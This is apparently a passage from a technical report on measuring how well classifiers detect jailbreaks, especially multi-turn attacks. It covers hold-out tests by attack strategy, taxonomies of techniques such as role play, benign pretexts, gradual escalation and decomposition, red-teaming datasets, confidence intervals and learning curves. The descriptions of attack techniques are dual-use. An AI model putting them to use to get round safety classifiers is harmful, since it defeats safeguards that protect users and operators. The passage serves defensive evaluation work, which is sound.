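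How strict a hold-out test is depends on what remains in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, most of them direct. Fomin's probe caught about 71% of these requests when only the collection being tested was left out of training, but about 45% when both were left out. For two collections of jailbreaks, leaving out the whole category made almost no difference (70.8% against 69.8%). Averages also hid large differences between collections. With only the tested collection left out, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench, so a developer should report each held-out group separately.

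The random split in Fomin's experiment gave an AUROC of 0.996, which leaves almost no room for improvement and so could have hidden the need for more data. The experiment doesn't measure how much more data would have closed the gap.

### What counts as an unseen strategy

A conversation's source is usually recorded, but someone has to decide how to label its attack strategy. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the more detailed sets of strategy labels, built from a red-teaming exercise. Forty-eight master's students at Sapienza University of Rome each had two hours to try to make Minerva-7B, a language model trained on Italian and English, break its rules. They produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, which the researchers labelled by hand.

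The taxonomy has three levels. The top level sorts attacks into seven families by how they work: impersonation and fiction, privilege escalation, persuasion, cognitive overload, obfuscation, conflicting goals, and data poisoning (here, planting misleading material earlier in the conversation). Each family contains several techniques, and some techniques have variants.

Most of the conversations have more than one label. Impersonation and fiction appear in 696 conversations and conflicting goals in 624, and the counts overall imply almost two families of technique for each conversation that used any. This overlap makes it harder to hold out one technique for testing. Benign context framing, where the user presents a request as something respectable such as academic research, was the only technique in 51 conversations and one of several in another 240. A developer who leaves out only the 51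 still trains on the technique in the other 240, while leaving out all 291 also removes many examples of the techniques that accompanied it.

The difficulty of the test also depends on which level of the taxonomy is left out of training. If a developer leaves out role play but keeps fictional framing, the classifier has still seen similar conversations from the same family. Leaving out the whole family is a harder test and supports a stronger claim, but in this collection it would remove half the data.

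Other researchers classify these attacks differently. *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) uses seven attack methods, and Hu and colleagues use eight groups. The table shows approximate matches for some of their labels.

| The user's approach | Giarrusso and colleagues | Cao and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning the model a character | Role play, in the impersonation family | Role play | Framing and disguise |
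| Giving a respectable pretext | Benign context framing, in the impersonation family | Scene construct | Framing and disguise |
| Moving gradually from harmless to harmful | Incremental poisoning, in the data poisoning family | Topic change | Gradual escalation |
| Dividing a request into parts | Decomposition, in the cognitive overload family | No separate method | Task decomposition |

Suppose two developers each claim that their classifier recognises role play without having trained on it. One uses the labels of Cao and colleagues and keeps respectable pretexts in the training data, while the other uses the labels of Hu and colleagues and has to leave out both role play and respectable pretexts. The second test is harder, although the claims sound the same. Readers can compare such results only if the developers publish their definitions and, preferably, a list of the conversations they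 left out.

### Two collections of multi-turn attacks

SafeDialBench has 4,053 conversations of 3 to 10 turns in Chinese and English, across 22 scenarios such as healthcare, education and travel. The 2,037 that Kim used to test compressed conversations are presumably those in one language. Human annotators wrote the user's side and adapted each message to the latest reply from GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM. They continued until the conversation was long enough or the attack had clearly succeeded or failed. Because the collection includes refused attacks, it is better suited to testing classifiers that detect attempts than those that detect harmful replies.

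The Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks set, by contrast, contains only successful attacks. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced red-teamers to attack versions of Llama 3 with special defences. For most requests, each attacker had up to 30 minutes, and other people checked the results. The final set has 537 conversations with 2,912 user messages. Attackers could combine tactics but had to name one as dominant, so a hold-out based on these labels has the same leak as in the Italian data.

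The 537 conversations also contain at most 283 different aims, because the attackers worked through the same 240 harmful requests for each of four defended models, plus 43 biology questions for a fifth. All the attackers were native English speakers from the United States or Canada with university degrees, so the set shows little about how other people phrase an attack.

Neither collection includes harmless conversations, so used alone they measure only recall. A varied test also isn't necessarily different from the training data. *SafeDream* uses SafeDialBench to test generalisation across attack tactics, but good results on seven tactics show generalisation to a new tactic only if the training data excluded that tactic.

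### A detector tested on 14,038 conversations

Hu and colleagues describe their data in enough detail for readers to check a claim that their detector generalises. The detector encodes each message separately with a 278-million-parameter text encoder. A smaller network then processes the encoded messages in order and can also use individual words from any message.

They trained it on 98,626 conversations, of which 50,287 were harmless and 48,339 were jailbreaks. The jailbreaks fall into eight strategy groups of very different sizes. For example, framing and disguise has 24,392 conversations, while context narrowing has 253. In context narrowing, the user ends by asking for an earlier harmless discussion to be rewritten in a harmful form. The test set has 8,182 harmless conversations and 5,856 jailbreaks.

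| Detector | Recall | Precision | Reported F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 92.1% | 95.9% | 0.939 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 90.6% | 0.869 | 5.8% |

The F1 of 0.869 reported for Claude doesn't match its precision and recall, which give 0.840. Averaging the F1 scores for jailbreaks and harmless conversations gives 0.869, so this row seems to use a different formula from the others. With the same formula for both, the new detector leads Claude by 0.10 instead of 0.07.

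The lead is large, and Hu and colleagues call the test out-of-distribution, meaning that its conversations differ systematically from the training data. They support this with a strict procedure for removing duplicates. A test conversation had to go if it matched a training conversation in any of five ways:

1. the whole text
2. an opening of two or more turns
3. an ending of two or more turns
4. the first user message
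5. the last user message

These rules prevent the detector from scoring well by memorising text. They don't remove a test conversation that pursues the same aim by the same strategy as a training conversation but in different words, even if the same generator wrote both. Removing duplicates is necessary for a fair test, but the remaining test conversations may still use strategies or come from sources found in the training data.

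UltraChat, WildChat, ShareGPT and OASST2 supplied the ordinary harmless conversations for training and also 6,665 of the 8,182 harmless test conversations, or 81%. The detector raised about 230 false alarms, an overall false-positive rate of 2.8%. If all of them fell on the 1,517 test conversations from other sources, the rate there would be 15%. Hu and colleagues don't report how many did.

Of the 5,856 test jailbreaks, 3,211 (55%) are marked as generated for the purpose. The training data contain the same types of attack. For example, the test has 469 cases of context narrowing and 729 in which a single harmful message appears late in a harmless conversation, a strategy with 903 training examples. The remaining jailbreaks come mostly from published collections, including 408 conversations from SafeDialBench. These may well be new to the detector, but we can't confirm this because Hu and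 colleagues don't name the sources of their training jailbreaks.

In 111 of the test conversations, the user replaces words according to a code. This is perhaps the best candidate for a strategy the detector had not seen in training, because it doesn't appear in any of the eight descriptions of the training groups. But these conversations make up only 1.9% of the test jailbreaks, and the detector missed about 460 jailbreaks in total, so it could have missed all 111 or none of them.

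The training and test labels also follow different rules. In training, a conversation was a jailbreak if the attack drew at least one harmful reply. In the test, each collection kept its own definition, and some, such as SafeDialBench, include attacks that the model refused, which the training rule would label harmless. The mismatch could lower the measured score as easily as raise it, but it leaves unclear exactly what the 92.1% detection rate measures.

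Claude had no training on these sources or labels, so the comparison favours the new detector. But the training data alone doesn't explain the detector's lead. When Hu and colleagues replaced the second network with a simple average over messages and trained on the same conversations, recall fell to 75.6% and F1 to about 0.83, slightly below Claude's corrected score.

The test therefore supports the narrower claim that the detector recognises new conversations of mostly familiar kinds, many from familiar sources. A test of an unseen strategy would be easy to add, because leaving out the 253 context-narrowing conversations would reduce the number of training jailbreaks by only 0.5%, and the 469 test cases already exist.

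The test conversations have up to 102 turns, but the detector keeps only the last 24 turns and at most 256 tokens of each. This truncation removes the opening of a very long conversation and leaves an input about as long as those in training.

The experiment also does not help determine how much data such a detector needs. Hu and colleagues varied the number of layers and the way the network combines messages, but they trained every version on the same data.

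### A threshold that failed on real conversations

The harmless conversations in a test can matter as much as the attacks. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, adapted GradSafe, a detector for single prompts, to conversations. GradSafe pairs a prompt with the start of a compliant reply, "Sure", and calculates the gradient, which is how the language model's weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. It then compares the gradient's direction with an average direction for known unsafe prompts and gives close matches a high score.

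To score a conversation, Sheta and colleagues scored every run of up to three consecutive user messages and kept the highest score. They used Llama 3.1 8B as the language model and the 537 human jailbreaks of Li and colleagues as attacks. They first compared these attacks with 183 harmless conversations that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about subjects such as cooking and travel. The AUROC was 0.984, and the threshold with the best F1 flagged 8.74% of the harmless conversations.

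They then replaced the synthetic conversations with 2,000 real ones from WildChat, a collection of exchanges between users and ChatGPT. The AUROC fell to 0.761. The old threshold flagged 90.85% of the real conversations, so an operator who had relied on the synthetic test would have blocked most of them.

Several differences between the two sets contribute to this result, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The synthetic conversations were more polished and avoided sensitive subjects. They were also shorter, mostly with two turns, while Sheta and colleagues matched the WildChat conversations in length to the longer attacks. Because the detector keeps the highest of several scores, a longer conversation has more chances to exceed the threshold. The original calibration data also had almost three attacks for every harmless conversation, and with that mix the threshold with the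 best F1 allows more false alarms than an operator would accept. Some WildChat conversations contained jailbreak templates, so a few of the 1,817 flags were probably correct.

A better threshold would have solved only part of the problem. Even with a threshold that allowed false alarms on 10% of the WildChat conversations, the detector caught just 40% of the attacks. Scoring one message at a time raised this to 51%.

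Sheta and colleagues also tested attacks from Crescendo, an automated method that escalates gradually, keeping the 149 conversations in which the attack succeeded. With the same WildChat conversations as the comparison, the AUROC with one message at a time fell from 0.810 for the human attacks to 0.502, which is about chance. With three messages at a time it was 0.305, so the detector usually ranked a successful attack below an ordinary conversation.

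Sheta and colleagues attribute this mainly to the neutral wording of the user's messages and to the detector not processing the replies, where most of the harmful material appears. Length may also contribute. The Crescendo attacks averaged 3.1 user messages and the human attacks 5.4, while the WildChat conversations matched the human attacks in length. The Crescendo attacks therefore had fewer chances to reach a high score, so it would be fairer to compare them with harmless conversations of the same length.

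GradSafe learns only a reference direction from a set of unsafe prompts, so these results can't show how a classifier trained on thousands of conversations would perform. They show how misleading a threshold set on clean synthetic data can be. A larger sample of the same synthetic conversations would have given a more precise estimate of the same wrong threshold.

### How many test conversations are enough

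If a classifier catches 90 of 100 held-out attacks, its true recall may not be 90%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 100, it runs from about 83% to 94%.

A test with no misses also leaves the true miss rate uncertain. If that rate is *m*, the probability of no misses in 100 independent attacks is (1 − *m*)^100. This equals 5% when *m* is about 3%, so a classifier that misses about three attacks in every hundred could still catch all 100 in the test. When none of *n* independent attacks is missed, the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate is about 3/*n*.

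| Attacks in the test | 95% interval if the classifier catches 90% | Upper limit on the miss rate if it catches all |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79% to 96% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 83% to 94% | 3.0% |
| 400 | 87% to 93% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 0.3% |

These numbers apply to each held-out group separately. Sheta and colleagues report separate results for tactics in Li and colleagues' human jailbreaks, and each of these tactics has between 23 and 156 conversations. Catching 21 of 23 conversations gives a confidence interval from 73% to 98%, which is too wide to tell a good classifier from a mediocre one.

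Measuring false alarms requires larger samples because the acceptable rates are lower. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of harmless conversations trigger a flag, a developer needs to test about 3,000 of them with no false alarms, or about 4,700 with one.

Comparing recall on a familiar attack strategy with recall on a held-out one takes even more data. If recall is 90% on the first and 85% on the second, a developer needs roughly 680 attacks of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

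Comparing two classifiers is easier if both classify the same conversations. Giarrusso and colleagues asked GPT-5 to recognise 91 successful attacks from the user's messages, once without their taxonomy in its instructions and once with it. It caught 60 and then 71. The separate intervals, 56% to 75% and 68% to 85%, overlap. But GPT-5 gained 13 attacks and lost only two, and if the taxonomy made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. (The test had no harmless conversations, so GPT-5 may simply have become readier to flag.)

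All of these calculations assume that the conversations are independent. The 537 human jailbreaks have at most 283 aims, and generated conversations may come from far fewer seeds. To get an interval that accounts for this, a developer can group conversations by aim or seed and recalculate the score on many random samples of whole groups. If 1,000 test conversations come from 20 seeds, the uncertainty may be closer to that of a test with 20 conversations than one with 1,000.

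## Measuring how detection improves with more training data

A developer can find out how much training data a classifier needs by drawing a learning curve, which plots test performance against the number of training examples. As Viering and Loog (2021) explain in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, many researchers also use the term for a plot of the error during a single training run. That plot helps a developer decide when to stop training, but not whether to collect more data.

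### Running the experiment

Suppose a developer has 8,000 labelled conversations and a test with several held-out groups of attacks. The experiment has five steps:

1. Shuffle the training conversations and take the first 125, the first 250, the first 500 and so on up to 8,000. All prefixes of a conversation count as one unit here, and so do all conversations from one seed.
2. Train a new classifier on each subset, always from the same starting model.
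3. For each classifier, set the threshold at the score that 1% of a fixed set of harmless conversations exceed.
4. Measure recall at that threshold on each held-out group.
5. Repeat everything with several new shuffles, then plot the average and the spread for each group, with training size on a logarithmic axis.

Each subset contains all the smaller ones, so the difference between neighbouring sizes comes mostly from the added conversations and not from a completely different sample. Doubling the size each time also limits the compute needed. The six smaller subsets contain 7,875 conversations in total, so training on all of them takes slightly less compute than the one run on 8,000. The logarithmic axis spaces the doublings equally, and Viering and Loog note that a linear axis can hide small but real gains.

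Repetition matters because a small sample may be unusually good or bad by chance, and because training is itself random. In Kim's experiment, recall varied by as much as 26 points between runs on the same data, so a ten-point gain between two single runs could easily be luck. At the full size, however, every shuffle contains the same 8,000 conversations, so the spread between runs reflects only the randomness of training. It understates how much the result would vary if the developer collected 8,000 new conversations.

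Fixing the false-positive rate prevents a classifier from raising its recall just by flagging more conversations of every kind. Each held-out group needs its own curve of recall against training-set size, because recall can level off on a familiar strategy while still rising on an unseen one.

Viering and Loog recommend choosing settings such as the learning rate again for each training set size, because the best values can depend strongly on the amount of data. If a developer tunes them only on the full dataset, classifiers trained on smaller subsets may perform worse than they could, which would lead the developer to overestimate the benefit of more data.

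The same experiment can compare two classifier designs if both are trained at several dataset sizes. Viering and Loog describe a comparison of logistic regression and decision trees on 36 datasets. The learning curves crossed on 15 of them, with logistic regression, the simpler method, ahead on small samples and the more flexible decision trees ahead on large ones. A pilot with 200 conversations can therefore favour a design that would perform worse than the other with 20,000.

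### A formula for the curve

A fitted formula summarises the measurements and gives estimates for sizes the developer didn't try. Checkervarty used this one for activation probes:

*A*(*n*) = *L* + (*U* − *L*) / (1 + (*n*/*m*)^−*k*)

- *n* is the number of training examples.
- *A*(*n*) is the expected test score, such as AUROC or recall at a fixed false-positive rate.
- *L* is the score the curve starts from as *n* approaches zero. For a classifier that starts as a trained guard model, this can be far above chance.
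- *U* is the level the curve approaches as *n* grows.
- *m* is the half-gain size. When *n* = *m*, the fraction equals one half, so the score is midway between *L* and *U*.
- *k* controls how abruptly the improvement happens around *m*.

To find the number of examples for a fraction *f* of the total gain, set (*A*(*n*) − *L*)/(*U* − *L*) equal to *f*. This gives 1 + (*n*/*m*)^−*k* = 1/*f*, so (*n*/*m*)^*k* = *f*/(1 − *f*), and therefore

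*n* = *m*(*f*/(1 − *f*))^(1/*k*).

For 90% of the gain, *f*/(1 − *f*) is 9, so the classifier needs 9*m* examples if *k* = 1 but only 3*m* if *k* = 2. When *k* is small, the last few points take many more examples. With *k* = 1, going from 90% to 95% of the gain raises the requirement from 9*m* to 19*m*. The fraction *f* is a share of the gain, not the score, so 90% of the gain on a curve from 0.30 to 0.60 is a recall of only 57%.

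Other formulas could be used instead. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) describes the power law, *A*(*n*) = *c* − *an*^−*b*, as by far the most prominent. Viering and Loog list 14 formulas that researchers have tried, including the four-parameter formula given earlier, in different notation. In the most extensive comparison they cite, that formula was among the better ones with four parameters when fitted to enough points. But they conclude that no single formula suits all learning curves and recommend fitting several.

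Some curves don't fit any of these formulas. With training data from one of Checkervarty's generators, mean AUROC on the test conversations fell from 0.778 at 80 examples to 0.712 at 590. The extra data presumably still made the probe better at recognising the synthetic examples. A formula that can only rise towards a plateau can't show the decline in AUROC, so the developer should look at the measured points before trusting a fit.

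### Extrapolating from an unfinished curve

Suppose the developer has measured recall on a held-out strategy after training on only 100, 200, 400 and 800 conversations, and the results are about 37%, 42%, 50% and 60%. These invented results fit a curve with *L* = 0.30, *U* = 0.90, *m* = 800 and *k* = 1. They also fit one with *L* = 0.33, *U* = 0.73, *m* = 500 and *k* = 1.5.

| Training conversations | Recall if the plateau is 90% | Recall if the plateau is 73% |
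|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.7% | 36.3% |
| 200 | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 400 | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| 800 | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| 1,600 | 70.0% | 67.1% |
| 3,200 | 78.0% | 70.7% |
| 6,400 | 83.3% | 72.1% |

Up to 800 training conversations, the two curves are never more than one percentage point apart. With 400 attacks in the test set, a measured recall of 60% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the data can't distinguish the two curves. But a developer who needs 80% recall would reach it with 4,000 conversations if the curve with the higher plateau is correct, and would never reach it if the other is.

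The two curves also suggest different points at which to stop adding training data. The higher curve reaches 90% of its gain at 7,200 conversations, and the lower one at about 2,200. Reporting only the half-gain size would make the lower curve look more efficient, although it is worse at every size in the table.

One more doubling, to 1,600, barely helps distinguish the curves, because they differ by only 2.9 points there. At 3,200 they differ by 7.3 points, about three standard errors. The developer therefore has to train on roughly four times as much data before they can determine from the experiment how much data to collect.

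Checkervarty had this problem with real curves. When the score was still climbing at the largest training set size, a higher plateau with a larger half-gain size fitted about as well as a lower plateau with a smaller one. For a third of the curves, the 95% interval for the half-gain size spanned more than a factor of ten. Medical researchers face a similar difficulty when planning how many patients they need. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) reports that extrapolation from pilot data has varied in accuracy, and that adding similar data from elsewhere to the pilot sample made it more accurate.

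Before relying on an extrapolation, the developer can check it with little extra work by fitting the formula without the largest training set size, predicting the score at that size and comparing the prediction with the measured score. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* distinguishes between the formula that best fits the observed points and the one that best predicts scores at unseen sizes, which may be different. If several formulas pass the check but give different predictions for the next two doublings of the training data, the gap between those predictions is a rough minimum for the uncertainty.

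Deciding on the next batch of data often doesn't require a formula. Checkervarty also recorded the smallest training set size after which no further doubling raised AUROC by more than 0.01. Using this rule requires no assumption about the shape of the curve, but the result is coarse. Even with eight draws at each size, the gain from one doubling had a standard error of 0.005 to 0.01, so the stopping point could shift by one step on the grid of sizes.

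A developer can then compare the next gain in recall with the number of extra conversations it requires. On the higher curve in the table, adding 100 conversations to the first 100 raises recall by 5.3 points, while adding 6,400 to the first 6,400 would raise it by 3.1 points.

### A low plateau or a slow rise

A disappointing score at the largest size may mean either that the curve has levelled off at a low *U* or that *m* is large and the curve is still rising. For example, two classifiers might both reach 60% recall with 8,000 conversations, one up from 58% at 4,000 and the other up from 50%. If both follow the formula with *k* = 1 and *L* = 0.30, doubling the data again to 16,000 conversations would raise the first to about 61% and the second to 70%.

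Adding more of the same data does little to raise a score that has levelled off too low, so the developer has to find out what is limiting it. One useful test is to train the same kind of classifier on conversations from the held-out group, using cross-validation so that it never trains on the conversations it is tested on. The result estimates the best score the classifier could reach with ideal training data.

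If even this score is low, the classifier's input may lack the evidence (for example, if it receives only the last message), the labels may be inconsistent, or the model may be too weak. A high score suggests that the problem is the training data instead. Checkervarty's probes reached a mean AUROC of about 0.98 on all three concepts when trained on data from the test distributions, so the synthetic data, not the probes, caused the lower plateaus seen with synthetic training data. In such a case, adding different conversations may help even though adding more of the same would not.

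### Eighty examples in 2023

*Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* (Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2023), an influential paper that predates the current generation of guard models, seemed to show that very little data was enough to train a classifier. It trained classifiers on 10 to 2,000 examples, with three random samples at each size. It used prompt-tuning, which leaves the language model's weights unchanged and learns a short series of vectors to place in front of the input. For Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model, this meant learning only 81,920 numbers.

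They tested two models on detecting offensive messages and unhealthy comments on a news site, and on judging the neutrality of answers to controversial questions. Three of the five test sets for offensive dialogue came from the ParlAI project, and the other two used conversations that Xu and colleagues collected by asking people to goad a chatbot. The table compares the models' F1 scores with those of an earlier classifier, which other researchers had fine-tuned on 24,000 examples.

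| Test set | Earlier classifier | T5, 80 examples | T5, 2,000 examples | PaLM, 80 examples | PaLM, 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary offensive messages | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Messages written to fool a classifier | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Dialogues between people | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot attacks, last two utterances | Not given | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
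| Chatbot attacks, last four utterances | Not given | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

With 80 examples, PaLM roughly matched the earlier classifier on ordinary messages and beat it on the next two sets. It scored about as well as earlier classifiers on the news comments. Mozes and colleagues concluded that an individual or a small forum could write enough examples to build a classifier for their own rules.

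The curves are less encouraging than the headline number. PaLM improved on every set between 80 and 2,000 examples, by as much as 14 points on the messages written to fool a classifier. The 80-example dialogue and comment classifiers also relied on up to 500 more labelled examples, which Mozes and colleagues used to choose the best version of each during training. On two of the three tasks, the result depended heavily on the model. With 80 examples, T5, which has 11 billion parameters, matched human annotators on two of the three neutrality labels, but it did poorly on offensive dialogue, and its AUROC on the news comments was between 0.49 and 0.57. On the messages written to fool a classifier, T5 caught up with PaLM by 2,000 examples, so the gap between the two models at small sizes is a poor guide to the gap at larger ones.

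The experiment doesn't show how much data multi-turn detection needs. Performance was lowest on the multi-turn sets. The conversations with the chatbot had up to 14 turns, but the classifiers received only the last two or four utterances. The task was to recognise offensive language, which often appears in a single message. In all five cases, the training and test examples also came from the same collection, so the scores measure performance on familiar kinds of conversation.

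On the chatbot attacks with four utterances, 25 times as much data raised PaLM's F1 by only five points, or about one point per doubling. The score may have levelled off early, perhaps because of the missing turns, or it may still have been rising slowly. The 622-million-parameter encoder that Xu and colleagues trained on all 5,080 conversations, together with single-turn data, reached 0.81 on attacks from the same collection. If the two set-ups are comparable, the task allows scores above PaLM's 0.70, and either too little data or the way prompt-tuning used it held PaLM back.

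### How Constitutional Classifiers scaled

Two years later, Anthropic published an experiment that addressed unfamiliar attacks more directly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. A language model wrote requests and replies for each category. The researchers then expanded this material with methods such as translation, paraphrase and rewriting in known attack styles, and fine-tuned one classifier for inputs and one for outputs.

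They varied three things separately:

- **Classifier size.** They trained classifiers of five sizes from the Claude 3 Sonnet series on the same amount of data, with the same settings.
- **Amount of data.** They fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku on different fractions of the training set.
- **Number of transformations.** They varied how many transformations they used to expand the data, with a quarter of the full amount of training text.

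Each experiment measured recall at a fixed limit on false positives, which is easier to interpret than F1. The test included 5,681 held-out attack attempts that used techniques and transformations not used to expand the training data. Recall rose consistently with classifier size and substantially with more data, and more transformations generally helped. The experiment that varied the transformations used a fixed quarter of the training text, so its gains suggest that variety helps even without more text.

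The held-out attacks were a harder test for the input classifier than for the output classifier, because they changed requests in ways the input classifier had not seen, while the resulting replies could still resemble replies in the training data. The output classifier did better on the held-out attacks than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that some of the held-out attacks made the guarded model write worse answers, which may have looked more suspicious. Larger input classifiers had a smaller gap in performance between familiar and held-out attacks.

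Sharma and colleagues report the amount of training data only as a fraction of the full set, measured in tokens, and don't publish the absolute amount. Their experiment therefore supports collecting more data but doesn't show how many conversations to aim for. Cunningham and colleagues found that their later activation probe needed only about a quarter of the available exchanges. That is also a fraction of an unknown total, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

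The test also covers a narrow range of aims, since all 5,681 attempts pursue the same ten questions about chemical weapons and vary far more in approach than in subject. The result isn't specific to multi-turn attacks either. Sharma and colleagues had an automated method that could write multi-turn attacks for training, but they excluded its output when training the classifiers for these automated tests. Participants in their bounty programme did try gradual escalation against earlier classifiers trained on such data, but the programme tested one system rather than a range of training sizes.

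This data was left out because the automated method also wrote supposedly harmless examples, and many were so close to the prohibited categories that they made the labels noisier. Yet data from the same method had improved the classifiers in the bounty programme. An extra batch can therefore improve or worsen a classifier depending on the batch's labels, and a learning curve drawn from random subsets of a clean dataset won't predict the effect of adding noisy data.

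Sharma and colleagues found that adding synthetic harmless conversations to a fixed pool of ordinary ones improved the classifiers' robustness by over 40%. Better harmless examples help a classifier catch more attacks because they let the developer set a lower threshold. If the classifier gives high scores to ordinary chemistry questions, the developer has to raise the threshold to stay within the false-positive limit, and more attacks then score below the threshold.

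A limit on false positives applies only to the traffic used to set it. The finished system blocked over 95% of attack attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers, and raised the refusal rate on a sample of ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points. It blocked a further 3.4% of real conversations about chemistry, and wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. A learning curve for this system at a fixed false-positive rate could look quite different if the harmless conversations used to set that rate came from chemists.

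### Small training sets for reasoning guards

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, give absolute numbers for a different kind of guard. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, supplied an explanation for each training label. They trained the guard on 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 examples, with four random subsets at each size, and tested it on benchmarks of harmful prompts and replies.

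Average F1 rose from 0.746 with 500 examples to 0.840 with 5,000, and the spread between subsets fell from 0.016 to 0.005. Using the full training set brought no further improvement. On these numbers alone, a developer would seem to need thousands of examples.

In the size experiment, all the models made the same number of passes through their data, so a model with 500 examples got a tenth as many training steps as one with 5,000. In a separate run, Sreedhar and colleagues trained on 500 examples for 50 passes, and average F1 was 0.828. Most of the apparent benefit of having ten times as many examples therefore seems to come from the extra training steps. The starting model scored 0.774 without any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on few examples for few steps made it worse.

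The point at which the curve levels off also depends on the test. Sreedhar and colleagues tried some of the same models on custom safety policies, such as a ban on tax advice, that differed from the categories in training.

| Training examples | Average F1, standard benchmarks | Average F1, custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| 500, with 50 passes | 0.828 | 0.864 |
| 5,000 | 0.842 | 0.871 |
| Full training set | 0.841 | 0.878 |

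Training on the full set gave no better results on the standard benchmarks than training on 5,000 examples. The score on custom policies was still rising slowly, though the last gain of 0.007 is small enough to be noise. A developer who looked only at the standard benchmarks would miss this sign that more data might still help with unfamiliar policies.

Sreedhar and colleagues conclude that reasoning guards need fewer examples than guards that give only a verdict. The main evidence is that their reasoning model scored slightly higher with 5,000 examples (0.842) than a verdict-only model did with the full set (0.832). That comparison doesn't show how the verdict-only model would have scored with 5,000 examples, and its performance might have levelled off just as early. Each reasoning example also contains an explanation of about 300 tokens, so a model may learn more from it than from a bare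 label, although single-sentence explanations worked almost as well.

*PSRT* (2025) reports an even flatter curve. Its method saves time by giving a reasoning guard a ready-made piece of reasoning, so that the guard doesn't have to write its own. On four moderation benchmarks, training on 2,500 or 5,000 examples worked about as well as training on 40,000. However, the starting models were already reasoning guards that had learned to recognise harm, so *L* was already close to *U* in the formula. The flat curve shows that such a guard needs little data to adapt to ready-made reasoning. It doesn't show how much data is needed to train a guard from a general-purpose model.

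### Multi-turn classifiers at a single size

None of these experiments both varies the training size and tests on long multi-turn attacks. The multi-turn classifiers described earlier were each trained on a single amount of data. Kim used 779 conversations, Liao and colleagues used 16,846 examples, and Hu and colleagues used 98,626 conversations. Comparing their results can't show the effect of training size, because the classifiers, labels and tests all differ.

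Hu and colleagues could run the missing experiment with the data they already have. They could halve their training set eight times, down to about 385 conversations, and retrain the detector at each size. Together, these eight runs would take less compute than one more run on the full set. If they removed one attack strategy from every subset, they could use the same runs to test whether more examples of other strategies help the detector recognise the one they removed.

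Liao and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on multi-turn conversations, but they kept the number of training examples fixed and changed how they built them. They trained two versions of their companion-chat classifier, each on 6,813 safe and 10,033 unsafe examples. One version learned from full conversations, and the other from conversations that stopped at the first harmful reply or just before it. Training on the shortened conversations reduced the false-positive rate from 45.9% to 27.05% and raised accuracy by 3.26 percentage points.

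Part of that improvement comes from the classifier flagging less readily. On the 857 test examples, the lower false-positive rate means 62 fewer false alarms, but the accuracy figure implies only 28 more correct verdicts. The new version must therefore have missed about 34 more unsafe examples, reducing its recall from roughly 80% to 74%. Comparing the two versions at the same false-positive rate would show how much of the gain came from being better at telling safe and unsafe examples apart. Repeating that comparison at several training-set sizes would show how many additional full conversations it takes to match the better-built examples.

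## Dividing the budget between kinds of conversation and examples of each

A kind of conversation is a group of conversations with a similar situation and form, such as dialogues between doctors and patients. A developer who adds 1,000 conversations to a training set can increase its depth, by adding more examples of the kinds it already contains, or its breadth, by adding new kinds. A learning curve that plots performance against only the total number of conversations doesn't distinguish the two.

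Suppose a developer has a budget of 600 training conversations and expects the classifier to encounter six kinds of conversation in use. Each kind needs 11 examples to reach half of its possible gain, and its curve follows the earlier formula with *k* = 1, so *n* examples give *n*/(*n* + 11) of the gain. With 100 examples of each kind, the classifier gets 90% of the gain on all six. With 300 examples of only two kinds, it gets 96% on those two, but if those examples don't help with the other four, the average over all six is 32%. If every example helped equally with every kind, both plans would give 98%, the same as 600 examples of a single kind. The better plan therefore depends on coverage, which is how much training on some kinds of conversation improves the classifier on the others.

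Earlier experiments favoured training on more kinds of task over more examples of each. In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) used an artificial task in which each instruction is a rule for rewriting a string of symbols. Models generalised to new rules once they had trained on enough different ones, even with very few examples of each.

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found something similar with activation probes that detect factually wrong answers. A probe trained on a single dataset was right 82% of the time on new questions from that dataset, but only 54% on average on eight others, where guessing would give 50%. A probe trained on 41 datasets from 14 types of task averaged 69% on the same eight datasets, which came from other types of task. Training on 10 examples from each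 dataset (410 in total) worked about as well as training on 800 from each (up to 32,800 in total), so most of the improvement must have come from the number of datasets.

### One method applied to three concepts

Checkervarty tested whether breadth pays equally for everything a probe might detect. The study, a single-author preprint from October 2026, trained probes for three concepts, each with several kinds of conversation:

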